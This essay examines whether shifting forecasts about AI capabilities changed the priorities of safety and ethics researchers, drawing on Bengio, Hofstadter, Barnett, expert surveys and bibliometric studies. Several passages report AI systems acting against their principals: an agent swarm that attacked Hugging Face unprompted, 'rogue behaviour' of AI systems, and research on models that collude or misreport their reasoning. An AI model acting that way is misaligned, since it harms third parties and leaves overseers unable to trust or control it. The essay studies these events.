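Bengio signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

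Bengio is the clearest case of a capability belief driving a priority. He had known Russell's argument for about four years without changing what he worked on. In 2023 the argument was the same, but his forecast had become much shorter, and he changed his priorities. He had also realized that people could cheaply turn a harmless chatbot into a malicious one, or into an agent that acts on the internet, but that is a belief about capabilities too. His case disproves the claim that such beliefs only ever rationalize priorities, although it doesn't show how many other people are like him.

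He wrote his account some months after the events, and it differs a little from what he told a journalist. According to TIME, he had a "visceral" reaction when he first encountered ChatGPT, which seems different from testing it for mistakes. In both versions, he took the winter and much of the spring to adjust.

Bengio thinks his motives kept him from changing his mind sooner. Most people want to believe that their work does good, and he found it painful to consider that his might do great harm. Before 2023, he writes, he had been "somehow looking the other way". If he is right, motivated reasoning made him less worried about AI, not more. As Kunda would expect, he kept the comfortable belief while he could make a plausible case for it, and gave it up when the evidence became too strong.

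After changing his mind, Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry." Wishful thinking is therefore a poor explanation of his new belief. But fear can also distort judgment, and he wrote that he often thought about what might happen to his 20-month-old grandchild. He accepted that biases probably still affected him.

Others have also found the argument for worry convincing for years without acting on it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) describes how its writer read Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster in 2022, found it intellectually convincing, and did little about it. The danger felt real only after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Until then, the writer had "deep down" doubted that extinction or serious loss of control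 was plausible in the next few years. In a survey, the writer might have agreed with the safety camp's arguments while behaving like someone who didn't. So when stated beliefs seem to have no effect on priorities, we may have measured the wrong beliefs.

Bengio added catastrophe to his priorities and kept his earlier concerns. People had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it took attention from human rights. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he replied that we don't ask people to stop discussing climate change for the sake of discussing child labour. He wrote that he would have understood the request if the people making it had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. He also wrote that threats to democracy and human rights deserved much more attention than they were getting.

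Bengio's change depended on his attitude to risk as well as on his forecast. In the 2023 post, he quotes Szilard's recollection of discussing the nuclear chain reaction with the physicist Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi gave it a 10% chance and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard. Someone with Fermi's attitude could have shortened their timeline as much as Bengio did and still carried on with their research.

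Like most of the famous converts, Hinton and Bengio were machine-learning researchers who belonged to neither camp. They had to question the value of their own work, but they didn't have to desert a cause or admit that their opponents had been right. Someone who has spent ten years campaigning for a set of priorities would probably find it harder to change them. Even the three prizewinners didn't reach agreement from the same evidence. Bengio has debated the subject many times with his friend LeCun, who still sees it very differently.

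### Hofstadter's fear without an agenda

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds could arise from lifeless matter. He told Amy Jo Kim in the podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter* (2023) that he had always thought machines could match human intelligence in principle. But he had expected them to take hundreds of years to come close, so he "wasn't worried about it". By 2023, part of him thought it would take five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea.

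Hofstadter had been losing confidence in his old view for about 20 years, so his change of mind wasn't just a reaction to one chatbot. He mentioned Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, programs that beat some of the best Go players, and machines that could translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. He was also surprised that language models could do so much when signals pass through their networks in only one direction. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network, and that this just showed he was naive.

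He also disagrees with people who call everything a chatbot writes meaningless. In the 1960s he wrote a program that strung random words together into grammatical sentences, and wondered why its words meant nothing while his own meant something. He decided that symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the real world. The words in his program tracked nothing. He thinks the words of today's chatbots often do, although he had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd. (If *n* is 1, the number is 4.)

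Hofstadter kept the test he had used for decades and changed his verdict when the machines improved. By Bender's test, a system that learns from form alone can't learn meaning, however well it performs. Two honest people who start with these tests could watch the same progress and disagree more than before.

The change made Hofstadter miserable. He called the collapse of his core beliefs "a very traumatic experience" and said that he thought about humanity's eclipse constantly. He had nothing obvious to gain from believing in it. But he had seen an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work and that the new systems might be as important as the wheel, so Hofstadter's change of mind is not fully independent evidence of what the machines can do.

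He didn't turn his fear into an agenda. When Kim asked what we could learn from the discovery of fire, he suggested caution, then said we might already have set the forest on fire and he didn't think there was any way back. The Decoder reported in 2023 that he also feared GPT-4 might undermine the nature of truth on which society is based. Someone can be convinced that AI will soon surpass us without having a view on where money and regulation should go, especially if he thinks it is too late for either to help.

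### Shorter timelines and less worry

In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which challenged effective altruists who expected dangerous AI soon. Someone had claimed a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous systems within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet against it, and two people accepted.

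Barnett changed his mind within months. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), he wrote that he had begun to feel that people saw him as "a long AI timelines guy", but that his views had changed substantially and his timelines were now shorter. By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose the bet, and in March 2023 he conceded. Besiroglu conceded in December. This is unusually good evidence that capability beliefs changed, because both men had put their old view in writing, staked money on it, and recorded when they moved away from it.

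Shorter timelines don't always make people put catastrophe first. Barnett came to expect more from AI, and sooner, yet by 2024 he was arguing that it might be better to speed it up. He gave his reasons that April in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he had begun in 2020. He stressed that he wasn't denying that AI would become smarter than humans, and he predicted that it could eventually replace human researchers. He favoured faster development because of his values and what he thought such machines would do.

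He had spent dozens of hours testing GPT-4, and judged it more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans. It reasoned well even about strange thought experiments that its developers had almost certainly not included in its training data. He admitted GPT-4 might only be pretending, but thought this less plausible. He also expected that people could check the behaviour of an AI slightly smarter than themselves, then use it to help align an even smarter one, and so on. He thought AIs with their own goals would be more likely to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade with humans than to overthrow governments.

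The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that experiments didn't support this plan. As he recalled them, supervising through a chain of increasingly capable models had helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers. If that result also held for smarter models, Barnett would lose one of his main reasons for thinking alignment would be fairly easy, though he could still point to GPT-4's good behaviour.

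Barnett and Bengio had both shortened their timelines, but GPT-4 reassured Barnett and alarmed Bengio. Bengio worried that bad actors could misuse such a system and that nobody could guarantee control of its successors. To Barnett, GPT-4 seemed to have learned human morality. They disagreed about danger and control, as the two sides in the 2023 forecasting debate mostly did.

Barnett's values widened the gap. He gave a lot of weight to people alive today, whom faster medical research might save, and thought that AIs would probably be conscious and matter morally about as much as humans. He didn't think he would accept a 40-percentage-point increase in extinction risk to cure ageing, but he didn't expect to face such a stark choice. If he came to believe that AI will be even more capable, he might be keener to hurry, because he would expect greater benefits as well as greater risks.

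Barnett lost some standing among effective altruists because of his views. He says a prominent member publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for cofounding an AI startup. He still considers himself an effective altruist, and complains that many others now treat slowing AI down as a sacred value. His company gives him a financial interest in faster development, so we should judge his arguments on their merits and not rely on his word.

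Other people in safety circles have changed their minds about things other than timelines. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, by a researcher who began a PhD in 2018, describes a move towards expecting shorter timelines and a slower "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A shorter timeline makes safety work more urgent, while a slower takeoff gives people more time to notice problems and fix them. Someone who makes both changes could end up more worried, less worried, or about as worried as before. In the 2023 debate, growing public attention to the danger made three of the concerned participants less worried.

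### New beliefs and old priorities

None of Hinton, Bengio, Hofstadter and Barnett came from the ethics camp. If an ethics researcher changed her mind about AI's capabilities, we would need to record separately whether her priorities then changed too.

People with left-wing politics can expect a lot from AI without putting extinction first. Examples include TechEquity and Bruenig, who told Transformer he worried that the left might refuse to use AI in campaigns and policy work while the right used it freely. But we have no record of either having a lower opinion of AI before, so we can't learn from them what happens when a sceptic changes her mind.

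Bernie Sanders has added extinction to his concerns. Hinton says Sanders was among those who contacted him about the risks of AI after Hinton left Google in 2023. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (2026) describes the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill that Sanders and his fellow left-wing politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released in spring 2026. It would ban new data centres in the United States until Congress passed a law to ensure that AI was safe and effective, share out its economic gains, and stop it from raising electricity and utility prices. Sanders talked at length about existential risk when he announced the bill.

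He has clearly kept his politics, since redistributing wealth was his cause long before chatbots. It is less clear that a belief about AI capabilities changed his mind. Without a record from, say, 2020 of what he thought AI would be able to do, we can't tell whether he revised a forecast or had never made one. Hinton may have influenced him, and a socialist might trust Hinton more readily than he would trust a chief executive. That would fit the explanation that people believe different sources.

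Sanders might also find the danger easier to believe because he likes the remedy. This would be the reverse of solution aversion, since a politician who already wants to restrain large companies loses nothing by accepting another reason to restrain them. But Ocasio-Cortez had much the same incentive and didn't come to share his view. She used "existential" about deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement, not human extinction.

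She and Sanders could both support the moratorium without arguing that AI might kill everyone. If Sanders became convinced that AI could never threaten humanity, he would presumably stop warning about extinction, but he would still have the reasons he shares with her for voting for the bill.

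## Whether capability surprises moved experts' views

We can learn how people usually respond when AI does something unexpected by comparing what large groups of experts said before and after. The stories of famous converts can't show us this. If beliefs about AI capabilities drive priorities, and a new model makes thousands of researchers expect advances sooner, some of them should soon change what they want from their field and their governments. Economists would call such a surprise a natural experiment, an event that changes something for many people at once without being planned as a test.

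The effect of an AI capability surprise is hard to isolate because other things happen at the same time. In the spring of 2023, people heard about GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction within three months, so any of them could have made people more concerned. But all three should have pushed priorities in the same direction, so the letters can't explain a case where forecasts changed but priorities stayed the same.

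### What came early, and how early

These are the main results since late 2022 that came sooner than most forecasters expected:

- ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, which cut Bengio's forecast for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years.
- High scores by language models on three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).
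- Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in July 2025.
- METR's measurement in May 2026 of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. It completed software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% success. Less than three weeks earlier, the record had been an hour and a half.
- The 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI says that those without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

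If the best of these manuscripts hold up, AI researchers badly misjudged AI's progress in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey in which researchers expected it to take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top journal.

We know how unlikely forecasters thought the test and Olympiad results were. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

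| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If someone gives many different events a 10% chance, roughly one in ten should happen, but all four of these did. The forecasters probably made one mistake rather than four, because they underestimated how fast language models would improve, and that affected every question. If we count the four results as a single event, they are modest evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, favouring it over the superforecasters' by about 2.5 to 1 (24.6 / 9.7).

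The experts' advantage also disappears across the full set of resolved questions, on which they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in whatever field they know, which would explain why they were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

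The people with the best short-term record disagree about extinction, so the rest of us can't simply adopt their view. The institute found that correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that beliefs about AI capabilities don't influence beliefs about risk. The accuracy scores mixed questions about AI with questions about hydrogen, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so a high score didn't mean someone had expected a lot from AI. The participants also gave their risk estimates in 2022, before the surprises. To see whether the surprises changed anyone's mind, the institute would have to ask the participants again and check whether those who had been most wrong about AI had changed their estimates the most.

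### AI researchers before and after GPT-4

AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asked them for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked how much more or less society should prioritize AI safety research than it does now.

The figures for 2016 and 2022 come mainly from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Those for 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, who also revised the 2022 date from 2059 to 2060. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The 2024 figures come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

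| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of machines doing every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Years away at the time | 45 | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| Want safety research prioritized more or much more | 49% | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, but the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety barely changed. In 2022, 33% wanted "much more" priority for it, 35% "more", 20% "about the same", 9% "less" and 2% "much less".

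The big change in priorities came before the big change in forecasts. From 2016 to 2022, the share who wanted more priority for safety rose by 20 percentage points, and the share who answered "much more" rose from 14% to 33%, while the forecast date moved by one year. Even the expected wait for machines of this kind fell by only seven years in that period, compared with 14 years between 2022 and 2023. If forecasts were the main driver of these researchers' priorities, the larger jump in priorities should have come in the second period.

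Their estimates of the danger didn't rise in 2023 either. The median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment stayed at 5%. When the question specified that people would fail to control AI, the median was 10% in both 2022 and 2023. On the broader question of how good or bad such machines would be in the long run, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

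### Reasons the answers might not have moved

A researcher could have moved her forecast for superhuman machines closer in 2023 without having any reason to change her estimate of the danger. The two extinction questions AI Impacts asked in both years set no deadline. If she was sure such machines would come eventually, and thought there was a 5% chance they would wipe us out, she should have answered 5% whether she expected them in 2060 or 2047. She should have raised her estimate only if she thought the lost 13 years would have made the machines safer.

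She might also have cared more about a small chance of very early arrival than about the 50% date. The date for a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027. Someone who thought a 10% chance within the decade justified more safety research already had reason to support it in 2022, and GPT-4 only confirmed that reason. This is what we'd expect if researchers have different thresholds and many had already passed theirs.

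The forecasts themselves may not have been very firm. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although it is hard to see how machines could do every task but not every job. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. A researcher whose forecast would shift by about 70 years with the wording of the question perhaps doesn't have a settled belief that could drive her priorities.

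But the shift itself looks real, since forecasts for both tasks and occupations moved earlier by more than a decade.

A bigger problem with using these surveys to compare the two camps is that AI Impacts defined "AI safety research" broadly, as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. Its examples ranged from long-term existential risks to policy research on the public benefits of AI. A researcher worried about extinction and one worried about biased hiring software could both have answered "much more".

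In 2023 the researchers tested this largely by accident when they gave some respondents an updated definition that added work on identifying and reducing biases in AI models, a typical concern of the ethics camp. These respondents gave almost the same answers as those who saw the original definition. Either the respondents wanted both kinds of work, or they weren't reading the examples closely.

### More than what?

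The phrase "relative to how much it is currently prioritized" can also hide changes in a researcher's priorities. Suppose a researcher thinks in 2022 that safety should get 5% of the effort in AI, and believes it gets 2%. She answers "more". A year later GPT-4 has alarmed her and she thinks safety should get 10%, but she believes it now gets 4%, so she answers "more" again. Her answer is the same even though the share she thinks safety should get has doubled.

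Effort on safety probably rose between 2022 and 2023, given a year of open letters and government attention. If it did, a steady 70% asking for "more" would even mean that researchers wanted a higher level of safety research than before, because otherwise the increase would have satisfied some of them.

One question avoids part of this problem because its answer doesn't depend on how much safety research already exists. AI Impacts summarized Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine may give us what we ask for instead of what we want, then asked how important the problem was. In 2022, 21% called it "among the most important problems in the field", and 37% called it "very important". In 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, the figures were 13% and 41%. The combined share didn't rise here either, so the moving baseline is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

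The surveys also reached different people each time. AI Impacts wrote to authors from two conferences in 2022, and from six publication venues in 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest. But they couldn't rule out that different kinds of people had entered the field since ChatGPT, or that different kinds of people had replied to the survey. The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

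Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, suggested in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that if researchers who worry about risk were three times as likely to respond as those who don't, the true share giving at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome might be about 20%, rather than the roughly 40% reported. A bias that large would greatly overstate the level of concern, but if it stayed the same in every round, it wouldn't by itself create or hide a trend.

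The 2024 survey is the first in which the extinction figure moved. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their answer. Opinions about the speed of AI progress also changed slightly. The share of researchers who said faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future fell from 38% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, while the share who said slower progress fell from 35% to 34%. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, according to Portfolio.

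So a few researchers may have moved towards the safety camp's view because their forecasts changed. Most still worried more about other risks. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The same respondents expected machines to outdo people at everything in about 18 years.

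All these answers predate the Olympiad result, and most of the respondents were machine learning researchers who had never joined either camp. Their answers suggest that forecasts can change a lot without priorities changing, but people whose careers depend on one set of priorities might respond differently.

### The same people, nine months apart

Researchers have to question the same people twice to rule out changes in the sample. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panel members predicted how much AI would matter by 2040, using Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

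The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a point.

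A forecaster could have responded to the news and still stayed within a point. One who went from 7.1 to 8.0 would have moved most of the way from credit cards to electricity and would still be among the 74%. Those who moved more than a point went in both directions, though they could all have read about the same models over the nine months. The average rose only slightly, partly because some of these changes cancelled out.

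The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI that outdoes a top professional in every desk job is 2047, against 2050 for the experts, assuming most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists. For AI that can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the dates are 2028 and 2030. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had been the more doubtful group, giving lower odds than the experts to every AI result that occurred. The two projects may not have involved the same people, but the shift looks like a response to having been wrong. Most superforecasters also have no job or cause that depends on the answer.

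Their near-term forecasts still seem too cautious. In the 2026 round, the median expert and the median superforecaster predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software tasks AI could do with 80% success would be about three and a half hours long. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos.

The panel can show whether news about AI changes what people expect, but not whether their priorities change as a result, because an estimate of a technology's impact doesn't reveal what someone would prioritize. Electricity was the most important technology of its century, yet few people thought preventing electrical catastrophe should be governments' first priority. Most of the panel's experts (57.5%) expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, so an expert could raise her estimate of AI's impact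 because she had become more hopeful.

### Forecasts that lengthened and shortened again

The harder test for the safety camp is a slower year, and 2025 was one for many forecasters.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. During 2025, he and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their forecasts for AGI later. So did Anthropic head Dario Amodei, forecaster Peter Wildeford, and the users of the prediction site Metaculus as a group, but Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers in AI safety, moved his earlier. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier, as did other forecasters who updated in that period.

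These forecasters define AGI differently, and some have changed their definitions, so the direction of changes in their forecasts is more reliable than the size. They also read each other's work, so when several forecasts move together, the forecasters may be responding to the same evidence or to one another.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had a strong reason not to lengthen their timelines, because they had become known for a scenario called "AI 2027". Within months, they were saying that the progress it described would probably take longer. Someone who expected fast progress only because it made his work matter would have disputed the disappointing news or kept quiet about it. The revision is good evidence that committed members of the safety camp can let facts move their forecasts in an unwelcome direction.

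We can learn much less from these changes in timelines about whether experts' priorities would change too. A delay of a few years gives nobody a strong reason to switch from catastrophic risk to the problem of biased hiring software, any more than Tom would switch to the hospitals if his estimate of the risk fell from 20% to 15%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that by autumn 2026 Kokotajlo was saying that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. He could have said this in any of the years when he was changing his dates. To test whether priorities follow timelines, we would need to see the safety camp's timelines lengthen by decades, and they haven't.

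### The alarm of autumn 2026

In September 2026, many more experts began to talk publicly about extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Without earlier figures from Irving and Williams, we can't say how far either of them had moved.

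The new models may not explain all this. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* article from that month, people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, even as the models kept getting better. They returned to prominence after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and other developers admitted to similar incidents. The attack showed both what AI could do and that it could do something dangerous that nobody had asked for. Sceptics in the 2023 debate had said that dangerous behaviour would worry them and that better performance at useful work mostly wouldn't, so if they are more worried now, they may only be reacting as they said they would.

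The first polls since then are only weak evidence of whether experts' views changed. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, says that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% had preferred slower progress, but that survey used a different question and a different, much larger group.

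Still, 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Most of those polled said the major risks came from how people would use AI and from its effects on society. The poll results don't show how many researchers held both views. If a good number did, many little-known researchers may belong in the cell that had no clear public example, the one for people who expect very capable AI soon but prioritize other harms over a loss of control.

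## Whether the two camps changed their agendas

A researcher can revise a forecast in a survey without changing her work. Her papers and her organization's campaigns are harder to change, so they are better evidence of her priorities. If capability beliefs drive priorities, ethics organizations that came to expect more from AI after 2023 should have moved some effort towards catastrophic risk, and safety organizations should have scaled back slightly when forecast timelines lengthened in 2025.

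### What each field publishes

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two fields study. Their ethics sample was all 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no conference of its own, so they built a sample of 1,780 papers by adding the publications of 35 labs and some individual researchers to an existing collection. They stopped collecting on 9 July 2025 and left out blog posts, where the safety camp does much of its arguing.

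They drew up lists of risks and remedies together and revised them over three rounds. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and assigned each paper to up to three categories. The results therefore depend on one person's judgment of titles and abstracts.

Ethics papers were mostly about discrimination, especially bias in automated decisions. Safety papers were most often about systems that developers had designed or measured badly. Typical subjects were poor modelling choices, unreliable benchmarks, and models that had learned the quirks of their training data. A researcher can work on these safety problems without believing that superintelligence is possible, a belief that people associate with the safety camp.

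Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. Only safety researchers wrote much about AI systems that improve themselves, collude with each other, or give misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Only ethics researchers wrote much about software that manages workers, the unequal effects of AI on the climate, and people who cannot appeal an automated decision. Even when both fields studied the same problem, they had different reasons. Ethics researchers wanted AI systems to be explainable so that someone could be held accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted explainable systems to help prevent the failure.

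Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared how similar the two fields' papers were each year. They used software that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The fields grew more alike, mainly because safety papers came to resemble the average ethics paper. If GPT-4 had led ethics researchers to focus more on catastrophic risk, we would expect ethics papers to have become more like the average safety paper instead.

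This is weak evidence, though, because the fields could grow more alike without anyone changing their mind about which harm is worst. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in both fields may now be using AI tools that make their prose sound alike. Both fields have also started to write about chatbots. A 2018 paper on how robots explore a room shares few words with one on biased hiring software, but a 2024 paper on tricking chatbots shares many with one on chatbots' stereotypes.

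Ethics researchers did take up one subject that belongs partly to AI safety. From 2024 onwards, more of them wrote about malicious use, such as impersonating people with deepfakes or getting chatbots to help with cyberattacks. Better models probably explain this, since people have little reason to misuse a chatbot that can't help them. But malicious use remained a small part of the field's work.

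### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap!*, a co-authorship study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures whether people in the two fields work together. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded the irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

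Roytburg and Miller then linked everyone who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. For safety researchers, 73.5% of collaborations are with other safety researchers, and for ethics researchers, 68.2% are with other ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both because a collaboration between the two fields counts once in the overall figure but also counts against each field separately. The three figures would fit together if, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two.

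If the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field. The actual figure of 83% is much higher, but the method exaggerates the difference. Roytburg and Miller label each author by all her papers, including those she wrote with the collaborators she is being compared to, so two people who have only published together always get the same label. And just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used terms from both fields.

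Their claim that the fields depend on a few go-betweens is also weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields, but when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, the same authors still appeared on about 53%. So most of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, and they would have many co-authors even if the camps got along.

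Neither study can show whether a capability surprise changed anyone's priorities. Roytburg and Miller pool their measures of separation across all six years, which would hide any change after GPT-4. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do compare years, but their sample ends before the Olympiad result and everything that came out in 2026. To find a response, someone would have to follow individual authors, for example by counting how many who had published only ethics papers before ChatGPT had written a safety paper three years later. A comparison of whole fields can't distinguish those authors from newcomers.

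### New topics and old rankings at ethics organizations

In the DAIR Institute's 2023 reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors put present harms first and dismissed "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. Gebru, who founded the institute, holds much the same view three and a half years later. She told Duran (2026), in the interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she was still telling journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". She called the latest warnings of extinction "the same old, same old, basically, with more money".

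Her priorities haven't changed, but apparently neither has her belief about what AI could become, so her case doesn't show whether her priorities would change if that belief did. We may learn only a little from it about how she treats evidence, because she is right that no machine god exists, and nothing that happened between 2023 and 2026 would prove to a determined doubter that one is coming.

Her account of other people's motives is easier to criticize. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had played up the danger because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. She then said that they were using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Either could be true at a given time, but if the warnings are self-serving whether or not a company goes public, we can't judge their sincerity from its decision.

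The AI Now Institute, which in 2025 attacked the promise of AGI as an excuse for present harms, now also comments on the kind of danger that worries the safety camp. Its list of press appearances between 8 October and 10 November 2026 has 18 entries, three of which deal directly with such dangers. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, told WIRED that there are real safety concerns as well as unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and that engineers already have rigorous methods for assessing risk. Her colleague Boyan Milanov discussed the rogue behaviour of AI systems with the New York Times and blamed companies for not following standard cybersecurity practice. Kate Brennan, in a discussion in the same newspaper, turned attention from "abstract risk" to "very real harms". Most of the other entries are about data centres, workers, elections and the power of large companies.

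An organisation can take up a new topic without changing how it ranks harms. Suppose an institute has ten researchers who study labour and surveillance. It could hire an eleventh to study AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and keep the same ranking. But if it moved five of the ten to work on loss of control, its ranking would have changed, because it would be giving up work it used to think was more important. AI Now seems to have done something closer to hiring the eleventh researcher. Milanov's explanation of rogue AI also fits AI Now's older view that the main problem is unaccountable companies.

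A list of press appearances is a rough guide to an organization's priorities, because it depends on what journalists ask about. Journalists were asking a lot about extinction in autumn 2026, so if anything the list should exaggerate AI Now's interest in the subject. Staff numbers and budgets would be better evidence.

Emily Bender has also kept to her earlier position. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says reporters believe people from the industry and put critics in the "sceptics box". If she thinks reporters are listening to the wrong people, more warnings from those people won't change her mind, which is what we'd expect if the camps trust different sources.

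### Longer timelines, same urgency

The test for the safety camp is the opposite. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many users, and people began to talk about an AI bubble. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for superintelligence to around 2034, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. If the safety camp's urgency depended on its timelines, that urgency should have decreased a little.

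Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, conducted after GPT-5 came out. Most said their timelines for dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year. Some were relieved, including the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who said, "Thank God we have more time." But the interviewees were as committed to the cause as before, and generally still wanted stronger regulation. Stuart Russell repeated what he had said in 2016, that the case for worry "isn't about imminence".

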